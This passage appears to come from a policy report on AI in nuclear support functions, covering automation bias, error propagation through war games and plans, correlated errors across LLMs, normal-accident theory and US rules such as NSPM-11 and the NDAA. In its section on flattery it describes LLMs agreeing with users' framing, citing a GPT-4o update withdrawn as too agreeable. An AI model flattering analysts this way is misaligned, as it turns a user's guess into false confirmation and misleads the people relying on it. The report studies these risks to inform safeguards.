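The opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output despite having good reason to trust it. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice had favoured the automated settings. A rule to trust the machine more would have helped on the Vincennes but made matters worse with the Patriot.

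False alarms are a common reason people stop using an aid, according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The launcher detector whose alerts are right 9% of the time could easily have this effect. After opening 200 pictures of fuel tankers, an analyst may start closing alerts unread, including the 19 real ones. But a colleague who sees only the LLM's confidently worded summary of the same alerts may believe all of them.

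Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably much too high. They counted a failure to switch answers as rejection, and their totals roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included rounds where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A cleaner measure comes from the physicians, who failed to adopt a correct LLM answer in 36% of the cases where they had first answered wrongly.

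### Fewer errors overall, more in unusual cases

An AI tool can reduce errors on average and still increase them in the cases that matter most. The figures below are illustrative, but the 60% is close to how often people followed wrong advice in the flight simulator and on the difficult questions.

| | Routine case | Unusual case |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a wrong answer | 5% | 50% |
| Person accepts a wrong answer | 60% | 60% |
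| Person wrongly rejects a right answer | 1% | 1% |
| Final error with AI | about 4% | about 30% |
| Assumed error without AI | 8% | 15% |

In routine cases, accepted AI errors add 3 percentage points to the overall error rate (0.05 × 0.60), and rejected correct answers add about 1 point (0.95 × 0.01). In unusual cases, accepted errors alone add 30 points (0.50 × 0.60). These totals assume that a person who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one, which is optimistic.

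Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a year, of which 20 are unusual. It makes about 81 errors without AI and about 45 with it. A manager who tracks the total will correctly conclude that the tool has nearly halved the error rate, but errors in the unusual cases have doubled, from three to about six. The tool prevents roughly 40 routine errors and adds about three in unusual cases, so it does net harm if an error in an unusual case is more than about 13 times as harmful as a routine one. That is quite possible in nuclear intelligence, where a routine error might be misdating an exercise and an error in an unusual case might be mistaking an exercise for preparations to attack.

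To do as well as unaided people in the unusual cases, staff could accept at most about 29% of the AI's wrong answers. When the physicians had been right and the LLM wrong, they gave up their answer 35% of the time. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the 35% excludes questions the physicians had got wrong from the start.

Staff might bring the 60% down by being more careful in strange cases, but only if they recognised that a case was strange. That would be difficult because the AI's answer would look much the same as in an ordinary case.

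### Whether time to check makes support work safer

Support work is usually slower than warning, so people have time to check, but they may not use it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one study in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions, and another in which people who used an LLM to research products tended to take the first answer they got.

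The officers who recognized the November 1979 attack warning as false had only minutes, but they had independent sensor data and it was their job to evaluate the warning. Officials had reason to look closely at the report about the Chinese ship because a boarding was imminent. There may never be a similar reason for anyone to check a wrong entry in a database of missile bases.

Adding reviewers can even lower each person's effort. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer who knows nobody else will check an assessment catches 40% of its errors. If three reviewers each assume the others have checked it, each might catch only 15%. Together they would catch 39% (1 − 0.85³), provided they tend to miss different errors, so the two extra reviewers could add nothing.

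Feedback is also slower, and sometimes never comes, so an analyst may have no way to find out how much trust the tool deserves.

On balance, slower work is safer if a particular person has the job of checking the AI's output, an independent source to check it against and a way to learn the outcome. A warehouse manager who checks an AI's forecast of spare parts has all three. A planner who reads an LLM's summary of a war game may have none, and months of spare time would then help very little.

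### Training, displayed confidence and judging first

Skitka tested several simple remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who used the same simulator alone or in pairs. Students told that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong ones. Those told that they *must* check followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Students whose training described automation bias and both kinds of error followed 2.59.

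That is a useful reduction of about a third, but the last group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. If the same training cut acceptance from 60% to 40% in the worked example, the final error in unusual cases would be about 20%, still higher than the unaided 15%. The training had no effect on errors of omission, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect on either kind of error. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from longer education, but their study did not test any particular course.

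Displaying the AI's confidence has a weaker record. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgement with a confidence level did significantly worse than unaided people, with about 30% lower odds of a correct answer. Wording may work better than numbers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." make people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depends on the phrasing. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested two ways of showing people an LLM's analysis of a prediction, and neither significantly changed how much they relied on it.

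Skitka had more success with a comparison. She asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine had failed, and told them how reliable each source was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly chose the more reliable source. This suggests that the simulator students followed the aid because they didn't look at the gauges, rather than because they disbelieved them. A briefing could likewise put the AI's record beside that of the best alternative source, for example "9% of these alerts and 80% of human sightings were launchers", but nobody can supply such figures for judgements about nuclear escalation.

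The third remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. People can still benefit from the AI when they do this. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

But judging first does not fully protect against automation bias. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that the LLM contradicted. The study had no comparison group, so it is unknown how many they would have abandoned if they had seen the LLM's answer first. Related techniques that make people stop and question an AI's output have also had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on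 people who used an LLM to write. Most differences were not statistically significant, and people who received a prompt about the assumptions in the AI's plan had the lowest accuracy, below that of people who received no prompt.

Having analysts judge the evidence before they see the AI's output is probably the best of the three options for an important final assessment, where an analyst can read the evidence in an hour. It is no use for sifting 10,000 satellite tiles, because analysts would have to do the work the detector was meant to save.

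Omissions also occur in sifting, and they need a different remedy. A reader can check a few of the reports that a summary left out to see whether any deserved a mention. Checking a few unflagged tiles would almost never reveal a missed launcher, because in the earlier example only one of the 9,781 unflagged tiles contains one. Airport security services address a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how often they miss one. An intelligence agency could plant fake launchers in the same way, but this would put simulated evidence of missile deployments into a live system and could cause a false alarm like NORAD's in 1979.

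### Flattery and group judgement

Unlike cockpit displays, LLMs also tend to flatter users by agreeing with them. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too agreeable.

Suppose an analyst suspects that a rival is preparing to launch and asks an LLM whether the latest images support this. The model may agree because of how the analyst worded the question. The analyst may then mistake their own guess for a second opinion and become more confident without any new evidence. This complicates the advice that analysts should form a judgement before consulting a model, since the model's answer may repeat that judgement. Analysts should therefore record their judgement where the model can't access it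 and word the question neutrally.

Colleagues are a less dependable check than they seem. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, even though both students in each pair were told to monitor the instruments. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a real colleague has other work.

Two analysts with opposite views could each ask an LLM leading questions and come to a meeting with a well-written case for what they already believed. The meeting would at least expose their disagreement. If one of them instead circulates an LLM's draft beforehand, the others may spend the meeting editing its wording and fail to mention the explanation it left out. A team can reduce this risk with little effort by having each member write down a conclusion, and the main reason for it, before anyone opens the draft.

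## How errors spread between functions

When one person accepts a wrong answer from a machine, colleagues may build their own work on it. This is called error propagation, the spread of a mistake from one product or function to others that rely on it. Whether colleagues can find the mistake depends largely on provenance, the record of where a claim came from and which people and systems altered it.

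### One error, followed from start to finish

The following hypothetical case involves only routine work. A rival state normally stores its nuclear warheads away from its missiles. During a crisis, a satellite photographs covered trucks entering a missile base. The state uses such trucks to move both warheads and spare parts. In a ten-page report, an analyst concludes that the trucks may have delivered warheads but more likely delivered parts.

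An LLM condenses the report into one line of a daily summary: "Warheads probably arrived at the base on the second day of the crisis."

Eight months later, a war-game designer finds the summary while looking for material on how the rival behaves. The designer writes in the players' briefing that the rival arms its missiles within two days of any crisis, which treats one doubtful event as a habit. The team playing the rival follows the briefing, and the American team considers an early strike in seven games out of ten. The report on the game lists early arming as a main cause of escalation, although the designer had written it into the briefing.

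Planners read the game's report and write options that forces could carry out within 48 hours, before the rival has armed its missiles. An instructor then asks an LLM to turn the plan into an exercise for intelligence staff. In the exercise, covered trucks drive into a missile base, and the correct answer is "warhead delivery".

A year later, real trucks of the same type enter a real base, and a junior analyst who has done the exercise reports that they are carrying warheads. The analyst's search tool, also an LLM, finds the daily summary, the game's report, the plan and the exercise. It adds that four earlier documents support the judgement. All four are based on one earlier group of trucks, which probably carried spare parts.

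| Step | What the record loses | Who could catch the error | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to summary | The likelier explanation | The report's author, on reading the summary | Observed with AI in the report about the Chinese ship |
| Summary to war game | The fact that there was only one case | The designer, by opening the original report | Games normally use intelligence; an AI error entering one is conjecture |
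| War game to plan | The difference between what the designer assumed and what the players chose | A planner who asks for games without the assumption | The Pentagon intends games to inform plans; an AI error taking this route is conjecture |
| Plan to exercise | Any sign of doubt | An intelligence specialist who reviews the answers | Exercises often rehearse plans; an AI error taking this route is conjecture |
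| Exercise to new intelligence | The common origin of the four documents | A reader who asks to see the photographs | Test data reached live warning screens in 1979; a return through trained habits or an archive search is conjecture |

The war game obscures the claim's origin more than any other step. Before the game, a reader could trace the claim to the analyst's report, but afterwards it looks like a result that the players produced, and the planners cite the game. Secrecy can make this worse, because a planner without clearance for the satellite report can't open it even if the reference is still there.

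*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024) cites research which found that few military models other than physics-based ones have ever been adequately validated. Officers still use models that haven't been to plan campaigns, so a false premise from a war game would not stand out from the other unchecked material that commanders receive.

Five people could have stopped this error. If each had an independent 50% chance of noticing it, it would get past all of them about 3% of the time. But the later people have less evidence. If their chances are 50%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the error gets through about 19% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). Raising the first person's chance by 40 percentage points would cut that to about 4%, while the same improvement for the last person would cut it only to about 11%. These figures are invented too, but they give a reason to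 put the most careful reviewer closest to the original source.

The closest real example of the full feedback loop is the KGB's RYAN programme, which did not involve AI. Moscow asked for alarming signs, received them and asked for more.

### The arithmetic of false corroboration

The junior analyst's four documents look convincing because agreement between independent sources is strong evidence. If a claim has a 1% chance of being true, its odds are 1 to 99. A report that is ten times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false multiplies those odds by ten, to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A second, independent report of the same quality multiplies them by ten again, to 100 to 99, or about 50%.

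If the second report only repeats the first, it would have appeared whether the claim was true or false, so it adds no evidence and the probability is still about 9%. A reader who counted one weak report and three repeats of it as four independent reports would reach odds of 10,000 to 99, or a probability of about 99%.

Two AI tools will usually share some of their errors but not all. Suppose each reports a warhead delivery in 80% of real cases and 8% of false ones, so that each report is again ten times as likely if the claim is true. If the tools make their errors independently, two reports raise the probability to about 50%. But if the second tool also raises half of the first tool's false alarms, its report is only 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true (0.8 ÷ 0.5), and the probability rises from 9% after the first report to about 14% after the second.

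Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence relied on false corroboration, and a correction didn't reach the people who needed it. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports from a single informant, codenamed Curveball, about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. Analysts thought other sources supported him. One was a defector about whom the agency had issued a fabrication warning in May 2002, but the agency never recalled his report, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used the information at the United Nations the following February. AI would increase the number of repeated claims that could be mistaken for corroboration, since an LLM can produce another fluent version of a claim in seconds.

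### When many offices use the same model

In the invented case, an LLM wrote the summary, the exercise and the final search result. If all three tools run on the same model, they may share a tendency to associate those trucks with warheads. This would be a common-mode failure, in which several apparently separate checks fail from the same cause. Unlike the copying described above, it doesn't require a document to pass between the offices, because each could independently ask the model the same question and get the same wrong answer.

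GenAI.mil makes it likely that different parts of the Pentagon will use the same models. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes having Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on the platform as an opportunity to get "a first, second and third opinion". That is good advice only if the three models tend to make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random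 choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Upgrading two tools to more accurate models may therefore reduce their total errors but make the remaining ones harder to find by comparing the tools.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. A panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of r is worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent voters. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8.

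All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimous answers were still right 91% of the time, so agreement was some evidence of correctness. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss of independence on a different task, where five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

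A majority vote can also reject the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. But the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and the majority was right on only 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Agreement among AI answers seems least reliable on the hardest questions, where a planner would most want a second opinion. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined questions on which eight AI answers agreed at the first attempt. On a medical test at the frontier of expert knowledge, the eight answers agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

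The evidence that different models make similar forecasting errors is weaker than it first appears. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. But Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the same outcome from each model's forecast, which itself raises the correlation. Two forecasters who gave every event roughly even odds, with small random differences, would have almost perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also found that human forecasters' errors varied by topic in a similar way to the models' errors, even before ChatGPT existed. This comparison covered only five topics, but it suggests that a human reviewer may share some of a model's biases, since models learn from what people write.

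### How much of the overlap is shared error?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, by Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), disputes the usual reading of these results. LLMs may give the same wrong answers because the questions are hard, just as two students can both fail a very hard exam question without copying. When the researchers added question difficulty to their statistical model, the excess agreement between LLMs shrank sharply, and in some cases reversed.

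However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the LLMs' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the results will not reveal the blind spot. They say they cannot determine which explanation is correct. Kohli avoided this problem by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item. Difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer categories.

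A planner can discount agreement among models without settling this dispute. If three models call the trucks warhead carriers because the photograph is hard to interpret, their agreement is weak evidence, just as it would be if they had all learned from the same misleading articles. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. A fourth model with different training might correct a shared misconception, but the planner needs a clearer photograph if the problem is blur.

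There is also a respectable case for using one model everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that this is less harmful than critics suppose. The paper is about hiring, lending and criminal justice, but part of its argument carries over. In Kohli's tests and in the Colombian study, the best single model did at least as well as the panel, so spreading work among weaker models could create more errors. An agency can reasonably choose the most accurate model for every office, provided that nobody then treats agreement between offices as independent confirmation.

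### Whether models can correct one another

Models that debate a question can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up exactly. Each team consisted of copies of one model. Three rounds of debate cut the disagreement within teams by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. Without debate, averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Larger models might do better, but an officer who watched such a debate could easily take the growing agreement as a sign that the answer was improving.

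Telling models to play devil's advocate did no better in *Unanimously Wrong*, where it overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing them retrieved evidence against their answers worked better. They then abandoned between 14% and 26.5% of wrong answers, depending on the test, and only 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. In the truck example, this would mean giving the model records of past spare-parts deliveries instead of telling it to be sceptical.

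Some pairs of models are better checks on each other than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of questions, using file compression to measure how much their writing shared patterns in the order of its characters. The pairs with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no relationship with this agreement. The finding is a correlation and was not tested on intelligence work, but it is a reason to compare two models' mistakes before treating one as a check on the other, rather than relying on different brand names as evidence of independence.

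A shared convention can mislead even good models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for using agreement between models to judge reasoning, but it describes a chemistry question on which all four models gave the energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. Similarly, models used for intelligence analysis might all count a "brigade" of launchers by American standards.

All of these measurements come from public questions with known answers. They show that different LLMs often get the same questions wrong, but not how often this would happen with classified nuclear material, for which no comparable results are public.

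### AI-written text as data

Once an LLM's summary enters an archive, another LLM may retrieve it as a source. The search tool in the invented case did this with its four documents. Pentagon staff are producing such text, and *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one official use. Other models are likely to treat a published government report as authoritative, although there is no evidence that a model has retrieved an error from one of these reports.

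An agency might ask another LLM to screen documents before they enter the archive. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this model would tend to admit errors it would make itself. When they used one LLM to mark the answers of others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the mistake.

Developers may also train new models on old models' text. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the previous one's output and found that rare content disappeared first, a process they called model collapse. Rare cases can drop out by chance. If one account in 100 describes trucks that carried harmless cargo to a missile base, a random sample of 100 accounts has a 37% chance of containing no such account (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model trained only on that sample would have no example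 of the harmless explanation, so later generations couldn't learn it from that model's output.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoided this collapse when AI-written text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Developers would meet this condition if they trained on an intelligence archive's original photographs and intercepts as well as its AI-written text. Ordinary search is probably the more immediate danger for nuclear work, because it needs no training and can return an AI-written summary the day after someone files it.

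### Links between conventional and nuclear systems

An error can start in an office that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Much of the equipment in American NC3 also serves conventional forces, and modernisation will bring nuclear and conventional systems closer together. Hays writes that new NC3 systems must align with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon programme to connect sensors and forces across the military services. He also warns against letting nuclear safety lose priority.

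Shared data can cause trouble because conventional and nuclear staff need different things from it. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Suppose an AI tool at a conventional headquarters labels every DF-26 launcher "theatre missile launcher, conventional". An officer defending an airfield may not care much about the warhead, so nobody corrects the label. American forces then destroy several launchers, and STRATCOM receives a summary stating that the strikes hit only conventional forces. STRATCOM's analysts would expect a limited Chinese response, while Chinese leaders might believe that the United States had begun to destroy their nuclear arsenal.

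Participants in a Federation of American Scientists meeting pointed out that AI could spread through overlaps between conventional and nuclear systems without acting on its own, because people grew used to reusing its output. An AI-assisted attack on a conventional system might also disable something that nuclear forces use.

Both the shared equipment and the spread of commercial models on classified networks are documented. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that the Pentagon wants those models to support data synthesis, situational awareness and decisions in war. When NOTUS asked whether the military's version of ChatGPT could be used for intelligence analysis or targeting, an official did not answer directly. There is no public case of an AI error passing from a conventional headquarters into a nuclear plan or warning. The report about the Chinese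 ship came closest, since it nearly caused a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state.

### Faster work and less time for checks

Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting expected faster AI analysis to leave leaders less time to decide, although supporters of AI in nuclear command often hope it will give them more. If an analysis is ready early, people may feel that they should act early, and the other side may hurry to keep up. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia similarly argues that leaders in a crisis between nuclear-armed states might feel compelled to authorise a pre-emptive response before they understand the situation. These predictions are plausible, but nobody has measured such an effect in a nuclear crisis.

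An LLM can help analysts write more summaries than reviewers have time to check. Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week, and comparing a summary with its sources takes two hours. If analysts write ten summaries a week, the reviewer can check them all. If an LLM lets the same analysts produce 40, the reviewer can check only 15, and the other 25 go out unchecked.

This example assumes that 5% of summaries contain a serious error, whether an analyst or the LLM writes them, and that a full check catches 80% of those errors. Before the LLM was introduced, about 0.1 serious errors a week got past the reviewer. Afterwards, about 1.4 a week do. At the same error rate, a fourfold increase in output has led to a fourteenfold increase in undetected errors.

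The office could avoid this by keeping output at ten summaries and using the saved hours for checking, or by moving some analysts from writing to reviewing. The time left for checks therefore depends on how managers use the time AI saves. There are no public figures on how review time has changed in nuclear offices.

In the earlier example of the trucks, the analyst who wrote the original report was best placed to catch the first error. Under time pressure, with four times as many summaries to approve, that analyst would be less likely to read the summary closely.

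### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation of accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that events follow one another too quickly, and with too little slack, for people to intervene.

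A document that cites a war game can mislead a planner into thinking that the game's premise was true, when the citation shows only that the game took place. Operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed. It had stuck open, and the reactor was losing coolant.

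Perrow's theory also explains why more safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can fail or confuse the operators. Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management, because complexity requires people on the spot to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow central instructions immediately.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He considered them a hard test of the theory because there had never been an accidental nuclear war or accidental nuclear detonation. But in the records he found a long series of dangerous incidents, several involving the safeguards themselves.

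On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar site in Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The satellite seemed to corroborate the simulated launch, and the confused operators reported a real missile on its way to Florida. The warning system detected no detonation at the predicted time of impact.

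In another of Sagan's cases, a single accident could have disabled both a warning system and the check on it. The Air Force kept a bomber carrying nuclear weapons in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or the equipment had broken down. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the base, commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

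Sagan added a political explanation to Perrow's technical one. People who fear blame have reasons to hide mistakes or to describe a near disaster as proof that the safeguards worked, so the organisation learns less than it should. An officer who had promoted an AI tool could likewise be reluctant to report that it had corrupted a plan.

### The reply from high-reliability research

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity networks to find out why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. The successful organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and rewarded those who reported their own mistakes. In quiet periods people followed the hierarchy, but when work became hectic the person with the most relevant knowledge could take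 charge, and even a junior sailor could stop flight operations on a carrier.

This answers part of Perrow's dilemma, because these crews managed to combine central rules with decisions on the spot. La Porte also objected to Sagan's account of the research. He said the group had described how certain organisations achieved unusual reliability and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident.

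The nuclear record is consistent with both views. Decades without an accidental nuclear war could be expected from very good organisations, but also from fairly good ones that were lucky. The incidents Sagan describes revealed unexpected faults in the safeguards, but people stopped each incident, so some safeguards worked.

The Berkeley researchers' cases show a limit to applying the high-reliability findings to AI in support functions. Constant practice can make people better at following a procedure, but it cannot correct a false premise on which everyone practises. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft thousands of times and learns within seconds whether each landing succeeded, while a planning staff may wait years to learn whether a premise about a rival's warheads was right.

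Perrow's theory also implies less risk in support work than in warning. The route from the trucks to the exercise was complex but loosely coupled, because months passed between the steps and anyone could have checked the original report in that time. AI could tighten that coupling. If agents automatically updated the war game, the plan and the exercise whenever the daily summary changed, the error could reach the exercise overnight. No public evidence shows that any nuclear command has connected its work this way, but Pentagon staff already build agents for routine tasks, and they would probably see each connection between two agents as a small time saving.

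## Institutional safeguards

Several American rules could have stopped the error about the covered trucks, but officials wrote most of them for other purposes, such as warhead safety or the control of armed drones. No public American rule appears to deal specifically with AI in nuclear training, simulation, war games or intelligence analysis. The general rules changed considerably in 2026, so even year-old descriptions are partly out of date.

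### Promises of human control

The promise to keep a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision is a 2022 policy statement, which STRATCOM's commander repeated to the Senate in 2025. It also had the force of an order for about a year and a half, starting in October 2024, when the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security, along with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework prohibited removing the human from those actions. SecurityWeek described the prohibition more narrowly, as a ban on any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons.

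President Trump has since rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it requires a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain a nuclear rule that outsiders can't see. The 2022 promise did not depend on the framework, and Correll made a similar one in June 2026. Human control is therefore still declared American policy, though a commander's promise is easier to reinterpret than a written prohibition.

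Observers disagree about how much the new memorandum changed. The privacy group EPIC thinks it does little to protect rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees more caution in it than the administration showed in 2025. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he didn't consider it "a dramatic break", because it emphasises testing and control.

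For nuclear support work, the biggest loss may be the duty to consider whether a more traditional tool would be better than AI. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that agencies had this duty under the 2024 framework, which also required them to assess a system's risks before using it. The duty may not have applied to war games, which might have fallen outside the three regulated categories listed in Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel.

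NSPM-11 covers more support functions than any rule about weapons does, because it applies to all AI that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security agencies adopt. That would include a missile crew's AI tutor and a weapons laboratory's LLM. The AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. It sets no pass mark for any of these qualities. A governance policy due in early September 2026 and standard test methods due in early October might set one, but it isn't clear from public reporting whether agencies met either deadline.

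### What Congress has enacted and proposed

The main American statute on AI and nuclear weapons is still *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Its policy clause protects three safeguards, all of which concern carrying out orders. Congress also encouraged AI in support functions in the section's "sense of Congress", citing more efficient planning and better models of how weapons work as opportunities. A sense of Congress is a statement of opinion without legal force. Congress asked for "particular care" that AI not put critical strategic assets at greater risk, but it set no test for planning tools or weapon models.

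Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* claims that Section 1638 of the act ensures AI will strengthen human decision-making. Encode is a campaign group that helped develop the section. The section is weaker than Encode's description because it puts no official in charge of enforcement and requires no reports.

The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. An LLM at STRATCOM would presumably have to go through the same assessment as any other. The act also creates a steering committee of senior officials. Its job includes studying the military implications of advanced AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists'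 *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reviews the act's notable nuclear provisions and mentions none about AI.

Congress has not finished the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July, eight days after a vote to begin debate failed in the Senate. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final act as pending.

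The Senate committee's draft, described in Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). Even a targeting ban would probably not cover a war game or intelligence database that planners had drawn an assumption from. Two less prominent parts of the draft would do more to safeguard such support functions: a repository of AI failures and near misses, and a study of how AI affects the skills of military personnel.

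### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, which it last updated in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of certain autonomous weapons. Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. Training tutors and LLM war games are even further from its subject. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon widen the directive so that a particular person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement in which AI proposed the target. That would help with targeting, but it would not address a false premise in a war-game report, because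 nobody at that stage is proposing an attack.

NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue a new version of the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to be public. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which is also a problem for the drafters.

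### Older rules for weapons, simulations and intelligence

Nuclear surety is the American term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's surety standards require measures to prevent accidental nuclear explosions, stop anyone from arming or launching a weapon by mistake or without authority, and keep the weapons secure. The standards govern the weapons, the equipment connected to them and the people who handle them, so they would apply to AI inside a launch console but not to AI that wrote the crew's exercises.

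The two-person rule from nuclear surety would be a good model for support functions. It requires at least two authorised people to be present for certain tasks, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act. Promising a human in the loop does not require this competence. For AI summaries, a two-person rule would require a reviewer who had the sources and knew enough to find a mistake in the summary.

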